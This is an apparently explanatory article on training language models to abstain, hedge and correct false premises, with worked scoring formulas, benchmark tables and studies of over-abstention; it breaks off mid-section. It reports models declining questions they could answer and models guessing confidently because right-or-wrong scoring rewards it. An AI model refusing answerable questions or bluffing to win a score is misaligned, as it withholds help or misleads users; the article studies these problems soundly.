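# Training Language Models to Hedge, Abstain and Reject False Premises, and the Cost to Usefulness in Different Domains

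## What it means to abstain, hedge or correct a premise

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes by predicting which words come next. It can produce a fluent answer whether or not it has the facts, and researchers call a plausible falsehood presented as fact a hallucination. Developers can train a model to say that it does not know, to say how sure it is, or to point out that the question rests on a mistake. But a model that withholds answers more often will also withhold some that would have been right. How much that matters depends on the subject. Someone who gets a wrong date from a chatbot may never find out, whereas a programmer who gets broken code can run it and see that it fails.

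A model abstains when it gives no definite answer. For example, if a user asks on which day in 1887 a small Welsh town opened its public library, and the model never learned the date, it can reply that it does not know. A model hedges when it gives an answer along with words or a number indicating how sure it is. If a user asks how long Greenland sharks live, a model with only partial information might reply that they probably live for more than 250 years but that it is unsure of the figure. A model corrects a false premise, which linguists call a false presupposition, when it points out that something the question takes for granted is untrue. If a user asks what Albert Einstein won his second Nobel Prize for, a good reply is that he won only one, perhaps adding that it was mainly for his work on the photoelectric effect.

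Hedges vary a good deal in how strongly they commit the model to an answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) had models choose from ten phrases, each tied to a range of probabilities. "Likely" meant 60 to 70 percent, "very good chance" 70 to 80, and "almost certain" 90 or more. Without a scale like this, nobody can check whether a model was justified in saying "probably."

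Researchers define abstention differently. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines it as refusing to answer a query, and counts expressions of uncertainty and refusals on grounds of harm as forms of it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a test built from 20 sets of questions, also counts caveats and replies that point out what makes a question unanswerable. A broad definition works well enough for testing whether a model avoids stating falsehoods, but poorly for measuring how much usefulness is lost, because it groups together replies that differ in value to the user. A user can still act on a hedged answer but not on a bare "I don't know", and may find a corrected premise more useful than what they asked for.

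Refusing a harmful request differs from abstaining, because a model that declines to write a tutorial on picking a front-door lock may have all the knowledge it needs. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sort refusals by the reason the model gives, which may be a lack of ability or knowledge, the developer's policy, or the wrongness of the act. Some refusals give no reason. Only a refusal that cites missing knowledge is abstention in the sense of the library example. The researchers gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, and most of the models justified their refusals on ethical grounds.

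Abstaining for lack of knowledge and refusing on safety grounds overlap inside the models. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes a shared commitment to refuse that becomes specific only in the model's last layers, where "I don't know" lines up with signals about knowledge and safety refusals line up with signals about norms. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, found that strengthening or weakening the internal signal for one kind of abstention also shifted the other kinds. Training a model to be more cautious about facts could plausibly, then, also make it somewhat quicker to refuse on other grounds.

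### Questions nobody can answer, and questions this model cannot

Wen and colleagues group the reasons for abstaining by whether the problem is in the query, in the model's knowledge, or in a conflict with human values. The designer of a system writes a function for each, with values from 0 to 1. The functions rate how answerable the question is, how confident the model is in its draft answer, and how well the question and the draft accord with human values. If any of them is zero, the system should abstain outright. For values in between, the designer chooses a rule that combines them, such as a weighted average or a cutoff. The human-values function covers refusals of the lock-picking kind. The other two separate questions that have no definite answer from questions whose answer this particular model lacks.

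When a question has no definite answer, the most common reason is that information is missing. In an example from Kirichenko and colleagues, a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram asks how much to give but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The missing information can also be what the user means. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" has more than one correct answer because more than one film has that title. In both cases the user can supply the missing information, so the useful reply asks for the dog's weight or which film the user means.

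Extra detail can't make the question about Einstein's second prize answerable, because there was no second prize. It doesn't help with questions about the future either. Wen and colleagues give the example of what the fastest form of transport will be in 2050. No person or machine can know that today, though a hedged forecast might still be of interest. AbstentionBench groups questions about the future with others that have no commonly agreed answer, and has a separate category for questions that depend on personal opinion.

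Other questions have known answers that the model may not have learned. Wen and colleagues give the example of the occupation of Christoph Schlingensief, a German film and theatre director about whom a model may have learned little, though an encyclopedia would give the answer. Questions about events after the model's training ended, which Kirichenko and colleagues call stale questions, also belong here. A search tool can find the missing information in these cases, but not when a question depends on the unknown weight of a dog.

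Older research on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, draws a similar distinction. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes "ambiguity rejection" from "novelty rejection". Ambiguity rejection is for inputs in a region where, for instance, the categories overlap and more training data would not help, while novelty rejection is for inputs too unlike anything in the training data.

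It can be hard for a language model to distinguish a gap in its own knowledge from a false premise. To represent gaps in knowledge, Itai and colleagues use questions such as who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*. But they took the title from a collection of fictional names, so nobody wrote the book, and the question could equally count as one with a false premise. A model has no easy way to tell an invented novel from an obscure one. "I don't know" is a safe reply in both cases. "There is no such novel" is more helpful if true, but the model needs to know enough to be confident that the novel doesn't exist, and if it does exist, the correction is itself an error.

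### Where training comes in

A model acquires most of its factual knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a vast body of text. Wen and colleagues found no research on abstention during pretraining.

Supervised fine-tuning follows pretraining. Developers collect example prompts, pair each with the response they want, and train the model further to predict those responses. The mechanism is the same as in pretraining, but the target is narrower. For example, *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt to teach models to say "I don't know", scored the model's predictions only on the answer and the statement of certainty after it, not on the question.

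In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses without being shown the desired one, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The scores may reflect people's preferences or an automatic check against a known answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) used groups of eight responses to the same question and compared each one's score with the average of the others. Training made a response more likely only if it scored above that average.

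Whoever trains the model therefore has to decide which questions get "I don't know" as the target answer in fine-tuning, and how much reward that answer gets in reinforcement learning.

### When an answer is worth the risk

Let a right answer score 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer minus L, where L is the penalty for an error. If the model has a probability p of being right, then answering brings 1 point with probability p and loses L points with probability 1 − p. The expected score is

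p − L(1 − p) = p(1 + L) − L.

Abstaining always brings 0, so answering pays when p(1 + L) is greater than L, which is to say when

p > L / (1 + L).

The right-hand side is the answer threshold. If the penalty for an error equals the reward for a right answer (L = 1), the threshold is 0.5, and the model should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. The threshold rises to 0.75 with L = 3 and to 0.9 with L = 9. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, and any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

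The formula also gives the penalty needed to make a model answer only above a threshold t, which is t/(1 − t). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) uses this penalty in proposing that tests state their thresholds openly. It prints the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, evidently by mistake, since its own formula gives 3. Terven and colleagues use a different scale, on which a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, so at a threshold of 0.85 a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. Both scales produce the same threshold because only the ratio of loss to gain matters.

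This is a version of the reject rule that Chow (1970) set out in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, a paper on pattern recognition. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to Chow's 1957 work on machines that read characters. Hellman and Raviv (1970) restated the rule in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, a few months after Chow's 1970 paper. Under the rule, a system finds the most probable category and rejects the input if that probability is below a threshold set by the relative costs of an error and a rejection.

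Chow's rule also works when an abstention has a nonzero score. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gives a general ratio for the highest chance of error worth tolerating: (cost of abstaining − cost of being right) / (cost of an error − cost of being right). If abstaining costs 0, being right costs −1 and an error costs L, the ratio is 1/(1 + L), which is one minus the answer threshold in the formula above. Suppose instead that abstaining costs 0.5 because it wastes the user's time. With L = 3, the tolerable chance of error rises from 0.25 to 1.5/4, or 0.375, so the answer threshold drops from 0.75 to 0.625. A model should therefore be more willing to guess when unhelpful replies have a higher cost.

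A model can follow the rule without precise probabilities, as long as it correctly places its chance of being right above or below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, as in an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), it makes no difference whether that chance is 0.88 or 0.96, because both are above 0.8.

### One hundred questions

A hypothetical model gets 70 of 100 answerable questions right and 30 wrong when it has to answer them all. It also states its confidence in each answer. It is 95 percent confident on 40 questions and gets 38 right, 80 percent confident on 20 and gets 16 right, 60 percent confident on another 20 and gets 12 right, and 20 percent confident on the last 20 and gets 4 right. This model is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches the share of right answers in every group.

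The table shows the results when the same model answers only if its confidence is above the threshold each penalty implies. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers. Selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Over-abstention means declining questions the model would have answered correctly.

| Penalty L | Answer threshold | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Selective risk | Over-abstention | Total score |
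|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 70 | 0 + 30 | 30% | 0 | 70 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 80% | 66 | 14 | 17.5% | 4 | 52 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 60% | 54 | 6 | 10% | 16 | 36 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 40% | 38 | 2 | 5% | 32 | 20 |

With no penalty, the model answers every question and makes all 30 errors. At the highest penalty, its selective risk is 5 percent, a sixth of what it was. The model has learned nothing new; it answers fewer questions, and the answers it drops would have been wrong far more often than the ones it keeps. As Hendrickx and colleagues point out, any model with usable confidence estimates can raise its accuracy this way, but neither extreme is practical, since a model that declines every question makes no mistakes and helps nobody. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without the coverage, and a fair comparison between two models holds coverage equal.

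An error rate measured over all questions falls even when the model abstains at random. If a model that would get 30 of 100 questions wrong abstained on a random half of the questions, it would give about 35 right answers and 15 wrong ones. Its error rate over all 100 questions would fall from 30 percent to about 15 percent, but its selective risk, the error rate among the questions it answers, would stay at about 30 percent.

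Definitions of over-abstention also differ. Itai and colleagues count every abstention on an answerable question, which gives 60 out of 100 at the highest penalty. But the model would have answered 28 of those 60 incorrectly, so abstaining on them helped the user. Counting only the 32 it would have answered correctly better measures what the user lost, though it takes more work because someone has to make the model answer the declined questions and check the results.

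The results in the table hold only if the model's confidence figures are accurate. Chow's rule is optimal when the probabilities are the true ones, but Hendrickx and colleagues warn that this guarantee is lost when a system estimates them from data, as any real system does. If the model's confidence were 95 percent on the 20 questions where it is right only 12 times, it would answer 60 questions at a threshold of 0.9 and get 10 wrong. With a penalty of 9, this overconfidence on one group of questions would lower its score from 20 to minus 40, below the zero scored by a model that never answers.

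But calibration alone does not make abstention work. A model that reported 70 percent confidence on all 100 questions would be perfectly calibrated overall, but its confidence would not help it choose which ones to answer, because it would answer all of them at a threshold of 0.5 and none at 0.75. Terven and colleagues therefore also measure how often a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. This figure is about 0.85 for the model in the table and 0.5, no better than chance, for the model that always reports 70 percent.

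## Why ordinary training teaches models to guess

The tests that guide the development of language models usually score a wrong answer no lower than a blank, so a model gains nothing by abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, traces guessing to two stages. Pretraining produces a model that fills the gaps in its knowledge with plausible text. Developers then compare models on tests where guessing raises the score, so later training does not remove the habit. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) revised the argument for *Nature* in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* and added experiments on newer models.

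### Facts with no pattern behind them

Language models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text, but birthdays follow no such pattern. OpenAI compared the problem to labelling pet photos when it announced *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. With enough photos, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no number of photos will teach it to work out an animal's date of birth. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

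To say how often this must happen, they compare writing a statement with judging one. Picture a test in which half the items are true statements drawn from the training text and half are falsehoods picked at random from all the plausible ones. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If there are E plausible falsehoods, count a statement as "judged valid" when the model gives it a probability above 1/E. Then

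error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − V/E − δ,

where V is the number of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration. More exactly, δ is the gap between the share of the model's own output that lies above the 1/E cutoff and the share of the training text that does. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, since a model with a large gap could improve its predictions simply by scaling those probabilities up or down.

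The factor of two comes from the way the test is built. Falsehoods make up half the test and are weighted equally, so each accounts for 1/(2E) of it. If the model misclassifies a falsehood as valid, it also writes that falsehood with a probability above 1/E, at least twice its share of the test. The other possible mistake is putting a true statement below the 1/E cutoff. Calibration then requires a matching share of the model's output to lie below the cutoff, and true statements there can account for at most V/E of all its output.

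Suppose a model has never seen a person's birthday, and its training text always gives a date. One of the 365 possible dates is true and 364 are false. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the cutoff of 1/364, so it classifies them all as invalid. It is wrong only about the true date, but true statements make up half the test, so its error rate on the test is one half. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7 percent, when the model writes a date. A model picking dates at random is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also about 99.7 percent.

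A real model's training text includes some birthdays and omits others. Einstein's birthday appears in many documents, while a private person's may appear only in a single obituary. The number of birthdays that appear exactly once can be used to estimate how many are missing, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the observations in a sample are of things seen only once, the next observation has roughly a one in five chance of being something new. So if 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the pretrained model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved an earlier version of this result, which the later work extends to models that receive questions and can reply "I don't know".

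This approximation is less accurate for smaller collections of facts. With N training examples and a share s of facts seen once, the full lower bound on the error rate is s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ, where E is now the number of wrong answers to each question. For s = 0.2, 364 wrong dates and perfect calibration (δ = 0), the minimum error rate is 18 percent if N is 100 million but just under 8 percent if N is one million.

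The bound is not useful for facts that the training text repeats often, such as the capitals of countries, which models rarely get wrong. It also doesn't explain why models often invent references to books and articles, since real references tend to appear in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks are a poor way to store references. The bound doesn't explain errors in counting letters either. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, while DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled out the word and found one.

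The theory applies only to models whose probabilities still match the training text, as they tend to after pretraining, so it doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A program that used a table of known answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, but it would match ordinary text very badly. Later training could therefore remove most of these errors in principle. A model that loses this kind of calibration to the training text can still state its confidence accurately.

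### Tests on which a guess always wins

On a test that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, the answer threshold is zero, so guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. Over 3,650 questions about unknown birthdays, a model that always guesses will get about 10 right and 3,640 wrong, but it will still rank above a model that always abstains. Asking the user what they meant also scores zero.

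Such a test affects models indirectly, because developers choose their data, their methods and the version they release partly by these scores. A change that turned wrong answers into abstentions would not change the score. If it also lost a few right answers, the score would fall and the model would seem to have got worse.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* surveys ten tests used on prominent leaderboards. Nine of them, including GPQA (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench (repairing real software), mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, in which another language model rates replies from 1 to 10, and even there admitting ignorance may score below a fair reply that contains a hallucination. Ten tests are a small sample, and some newer ones, such as AA-Omniscience, subtract points for errors, but the survey covers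 much of what companies quoted when they released models in 2025.

OpenAI's own models show how much an accuracy score can hide. The company compared two of them on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

The older o4-mini was two percentage points more accurate than the newer model, but it also gave 49 more wrong answers per hundred questions. If a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns zero and an error loses L points, o4-mini scores higher only when L is below 2/49, or about 0.04. A user would therefore have to consider wrong answers almost harmless to prefer it. The newer model was still not very cautious. It was wrong on 54 percent of the questions it chose to answer, and with L set to 1 it would score below zero, so it would have done better by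 never answering.

### Putting the penalty in the question

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes that each test question state how confident the model must be to answer, along with a penalty for wrong answers that makes this threshold worth following. Earlier versions of the American SAT penalized wrong answers, as have several Indian entrance examinations. The paper adds that the model should be told the penalty, and that the change should be made to the tests everyone already uses, because a few extra hallucination tests would have little effect while hundreds of others reward guessing.

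Telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer matters because people disagree about how bad an error is. An invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. If a test doesn't state its penalty, a model that abstains often will score best at some penalties, and one that rarely abstains will score best at others. Once the question states the penalty, the best policy is always to answer when the chance of being right is above the stated threshold and to abstain otherwise. Testers can check whether a model does this by comparing its right and wrong answers as the threshold rises, without asking it for a confidence figure.

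Kalai and colleagues tried the idea on SimpleQA with four leading models of late 2025. They also gave each model a simple check against hallucination, in which it answered a question twice, judged whether the answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. In the table, a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0, and an error either 0 (the accuracy columns) or −1 (the other columns).

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Errors cost 1, model not told | Errors cost 1, model told | Model told, with check |
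|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a company judging it by accuracy would have rejected it. When the scoring rule was stated, the check helped all four. Stating the rule without the check raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, so these models could hold back from guessing to some extent when given a reason.

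When the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by abstaining every time. They knew the rule, but evidently could not tell well enough which of their answers were wrong.

The experiment also included a version in which the prompt said that only right answers would count. The models with the check again did slightly better, but this is weaker evidence for the check, because the researchers had replaced it with a procedure that picked the better of two answers. The result for Claude Opus 4.5 is more informative. Its accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when it was told to guess. The scores in the table imply that it had been declining about a third of the questions, so if the gain came from those, it could have answered roughly a quarter of them correctly. Declining them was correct with a threshold of 0.5, but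 a user who didn't mind errors would have lost those right answers.

### Would people use a chatbot that often declines?

Wei Xing argued in a September 2025 article that people would leave a chatbot that kept declining to answer. Xing also objected to the expense, since a model needs extra computation to estimate its uncertainty.

Some methods do take more computation. The consistency check just described, for example, calls the model three times instead of once. But training can also teach a model to abstain in its ordinary reply, which adds no calls. When it announced *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, OpenAI had argued that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy. A small model with no Māori can abstain when it gets a question in Māori, whereas one with a little has to estimate whether it has enough to answer.

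Losing users is the more serious worry. It is partly about where to set the confidence threshold, because the general form of Chow's rule already includes a penalty for unhelpful replies, and a larger penalty lowers the threshold. A model that follows stated thresholds can also guess freely when asked for pub quiz team names and hold back when asked about a drug dose. But users rarely state a threshold, as Kalai and colleagues concede, so the company has to choose a default. Xing's argument applies to that choice, because confident replies please users immediately and many of the errors in them go unnoticed.

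The 52 percent abstention rate for gpt-5-thinking-mini comes from questions such as which years Santa Anna was vice president of Mexico. Everyday requests for recipes or help with a letter would lead to far fewer abstentions. OpenAI released the model despite its abstentions, which suggests that the company did not expect them to drive many people away. Testing Xing's prediction properly would require varying the abstention rate among real users and counting how many came back.

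### Reporting what a model declines

An overall abstention rate doesn't show whether a model declines the right questions. In *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (September 2026), Ravikumar proposed that leaderboards report abstention rates separately for different types of problem, next to accuracy. Some questions are impossible for the model to answer, such as the current time in a named town when it has no clock or search tool, so the tester knows that abstaining is correct. For ordinary factual questions, the correct choice depends on what the particular model knows, which is much harder to establish, so Ravikumar suggests grouping these by subject or difficulty for now.

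The breakdown would also show which users lose useful answers when a model is cautious. A model may be right to decline many medical questions in Swahili if its Swahili is poor. But it may also be declining questions it could have answered as accurately as the English ones. Comparing its accuracy on the Swahili and English questions it does answer, at equal difficulty, helps distinguish these cases.

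Ravikumar would combine these figures with separate scores for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, shown over a range of thresholds, and with a measure of calibration. Applying the scoring to older SimpleQA results changes the ranking. GPT-4o came second of eight models on accuracy, with 38.2 percent right and 60.8 percent wrong. When 1 point was deducted for each error, it fell to sixth, below Claude 3 Haiku, which answered only a quarter of the questions and got 5.1 percent of the total right. All eight scored below zero, so a model that never answered would have ranked first. The range of thresholds therefore matters because it shows how small the penalty for errors must be before each model becomes worth consulting.

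Ravikumar acknowledges that the proposal suits questions with short, definite answers, and that nobody has a clear equivalent for long essays or for conversations in which the model commits itself gradually. Ravikumar also maintains that the reform is necessary, but would withdraw that claim if training for honesty alone brought the remaining error below 10 percent on a suitable abstention test. "Necessary" is probably too strong, because companies have already used such training to make models more willing to abstain. Abstention rose from 1 to 52 percent between OpenAI's two small models while the main leaderboards gave no credit for it. Better scoring would still make such changes easier for a company to justify.

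### Training for reasoning weakens abstention

Right-or-wrong scoring affects a model more directly when developers use it as the reward in reinforcement learning, and not only to choose between models. This is how they often train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Mathematics suits this training because a program can compare the final answer with a known solution. A match scores 1 and anything else, including "I don't know", scores 0, so the training itself encourages the model to guess.

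Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models for this damage with AbstentionBench, which has more than 35,000 questions. To cover mathematics and science, they took problems from existing tests and deleted everything before the final question, leaving, for example, only "How many apples were left?" from a problem about a shop's sales. Another language model classified each reply as an abstention or not. It agreed with human labels 88 percent of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

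The reasoning models DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1 abstained 24 percent less often on average than the ordinary models they were built from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B, on questions that called for abstention. The drop appeared even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training is meant to improve performance. When the researchers let s1.1 reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512, its accuracy on answerable problems rose, but its abstention on unanswerable ones stayed level on one set and fell on another. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results in a similar trial. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than small ones, with almost no difference between the Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

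Two pairs are weak evidence for a general rule, and they don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because both reasoning models learned from solutions written by another model. A comparison of successive versions of Tülu 3, which its developers published after each stage of training, comes closer to isolating that effect. Supervised fine-tuning and the next stage, training on preferences between responses, mostly improved abstention, though it got worse on questions with missing context. The last stage, reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, reduced abstention.

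The models often seem to detect a problem with the question and answer anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of doubt in the written reasoning than in the final answers, which remained definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally detect whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain when it can't. If so, some of the lost abstention should be easy to recover. A system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's question) describing when to abstain did raise the abstention rate in both reasoning and ordinary models, without many more abstentions on answerable questions.

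In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) tested four small models before and after reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition problems. All four abstained less often after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30 percent of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and only 8 percent afterwards. Every prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if they did not know, but the training did not reward that reply.

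Ravikumar describes a 2026 study by Yin and colleagues which suggests that the damage can spread beyond mathematics. The study looked at models that can call outside tools, such as a search engine. Reinforcement learning on school mathematics, with no tools involved, made the models more likely to call tools that were unavailable or irrelevant. Prompting the models not to do this helped only a little, and further training against it made them less useful.

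Song and colleagues found a fairly cheap repair for unanswerable problems. They had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite competition problems so that nobody could solve them. In one, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive whole numbers, and the solver must find it from the average of the rest. The rewritten version no longer says that the list starts at 1. A model with the standard training assumed a list of 18 numbers and answered 37, while a model trained with rewritten problems saw that many lists would fit and said that it didn't know. Replacing 10 percent of the training problems with such rewrites gave these results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

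| Test | Standard training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| *Share of unanswerable questions declined* | | |
| Word problems | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| Factual questions | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| Rewritten competition problems | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| *Accuracy on answerable problems* | | |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Mixed competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Undergraduate mathematics (Minerva) | 0.23 | 0.19 |
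| 2023 American competition problems | 0.57 | 0.50 |

The researchers call the loss of accuracy minimal. It is small compared with the gain in abstention, but on the undergraduate problems the model gave about a sixth fewer correct answers. Some of the loss may come from flawed training data. A manual check found about 13 percent of o3-mini's rewrites faulty, and a rewritten problem that can still be solved teaches the model to decline answerable questions. Accuracy fell further when a larger share of the training problems was unanswerable. With half of them unanswerable, the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 0.36 to 0.25. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, barely changed with 10 percent unanswerable problems and needed 30 percent before it declined reliably.

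This training used only mathematics, yet the model's score on factual questions rose from 0.09 to 0.99. However, all the factual questions in the test were unanswerable, and all the answerable ones were mathematical, so a model that declined every question outside mathematics would have scored 1.00. The test therefore doesn't show how many answerable factual questions the repaired model would also decline.

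The fix also leaves the incentive to guess on questions that have an answer, because "I don't know" earns a point only if the problem is unanswerable. When a problem clearly has a solution, a guess with a 5 percent chance of being right still has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance. The model learns to recognise unanswerable questions, which is a different skill from recognising the limits of its own knowledge.

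## Fine-tuning on examples of what the model does not know

To teach a model the limits of its knowledge, developers need examples written for that model. When OpenAI (2022) launched ChatGPT, it noted that people write the target responses, but the ideal response depends on what the model knows rather than what the writer knows. If a trainer's response names the author of an obscure novel, a model that never learned the author is trained to guess. If the trainer writes "I don't know" instead, a model that does know the author is trained to withhold the answer. OpenAI added that training for more caution made the model decline questions it could answer correctly. ChatGPT might also claim not to know something, then answer correctly when the user rephrased the question.

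### Testing the model before writing the examples

The usual way round this is to find out what the model knows first and write the target responses afterwards. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, did this with Meta's Llama 2 Chat and 8,000 questions from TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia with known answers. The basic recipe has five steps:

1. Ask the model each question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words so that the answers can differ.
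2. Compare the answers with the reference answer and work out what share are right.
3. Label the question "known" if that share reaches a chosen cutoff, and "unknown" if it doesn't.
4. Write the target response, which is a correct answer for a known question and "I don't know" for an unknown one.
5. Fine-tune the model on the questions and their targets.

One example question asks for the name of the dwarf who is a main character in *The Lord of the Rings*. The model correctly answers Gimli in three out of ten attempts. Yang and colleagues set the cutoff at 0.1, so an accuracy of 0.3 counts as known and the target response names Gimli. With a cutoff of 0.5, the target would be "I don't know".

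The cutoff works much like an answer threshold. By the formula t/(1 − t), a cutoff of 0.1 suits a user for whom a wrong answer does only a ninth as much harm as a right answer does good. At a 30 percent chance of being right, answering makes sense only if that ratio is below 3/7, or about 0.43. This comparison slightly understates the case for the low cutoff, because training on "Gimli" may also make the model more likely to give the right answer.

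Yang and colleagues also tried targets that keep more of the information from the ten samples. In one version, the target begins "I'm not completely sure about this, but" and then names Gimli. In another, the question appears in the training data ten times, three times with the right answer and seven times with an apology for not being able to answer.

Ten samples give only a rough estimate. If the model has a 10 percent chance of being right, all ten answers will be wrong about 35 percent of the time, and the question will get the wrong label. *R-Tuning* took a single answer to each question, so a question that the model gets right 70 percent of the time had a 30 percent chance of being labeled unknown. Its targets also differed in that they always contained the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" or "I am unsure". This is a hedge, though a developer can turn it into abstention by hiding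 the answers marked unsure.

After this training, three models declined between 87 and 99 percent of the questions in three unanswerable sets, compared with 1 to 35 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. The factual questions in Song and colleagues' test were also all unanswerable. On answerable questions, *R-Tuning* measured how well the models' confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. A 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 52 to 69 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, but the smallest model hardly improved, and the middle one got worse on one set of unfamiliar topics.

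### Counting the right answers lost

*Alignment for Honesty* introduced two scores that compare a model before and after training. The prudence score is the share of questions the model now declines among those it fails to answer correctly both before and after training. The over-conservativeness score is the share it now declines among questions it used to get right, so it measures over-abstention directly. The table shows both scores, in percent, for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat on TriviaQA. Accuracy includes replies in which the model gives the right answer but also says it does not know.

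| Method | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0 | 73.7 |
| Prompt that allows declining | 33.8 | 12.5 | 64.7 |
| Known/unknown cutoff at 0.1 | 47.7 | 9.9 | 71.3 |
| Confidence stated in words | 58.9 | 10.7 | 73.3 |
| Ten copies of each question | 67.7 | 15.9 | 68.9 |

Training with the cutoff worked better than the prompt on every measure, and so did stating confidence in words. Yang and colleagues rank the methods by averaging prudence with 100 minus over-conservativeness, which puts the ten-copy version first. But the original model got almost three times as many questions right as wrong, so a point of over-conservativeness represents more questions than a point of prudence. Out of 100 questions, the ten-copy version declined about 12 that the original had answered correctly and at most 18 that it had not. That trade is worthwhile only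 if avoiding a wrong answer is worth more than about two-thirds as much as giving a right one.

The ten-copy version's over-conservativeness rose to 24 percent on real search queries from outside the training questions, while its prudence stayed at about 65 percent. The training seems to have done little harm to everyday tasks such as summarising and creative writing, since GPT-4's average rating of the replies fell only from 8.62 to 8.56 out of 10.

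### Why new facts encourage guessing

Ordinary fine-tuning does not check what the model already knows, and this can make the model worse. Yang and colleagues trained a comparison model on the same 8,000 questions, with the reference answer as the target for every question the original model did not know. The original model was very unlikely to have known the answers to about a quarter of them. On 1,000 easy questions that the original model had always answered correctly, the comparison model's accuracy fell to 88 percent, while the models trained to decline unknown questions scored about 96 percent.

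Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied the effect under tighter control by fine-tuning Google's PaLM 2-S on a fixed number of simple factual questions and varying how many were new to the model. They collected 170 answers to each question from the model, using ten different prompts, and counted a fact as unknown only if every answer was wrong.

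The model learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones much more slowly. Its accuracy on separate test questions peaked when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones, and then declined. A straight line fitted the results well:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

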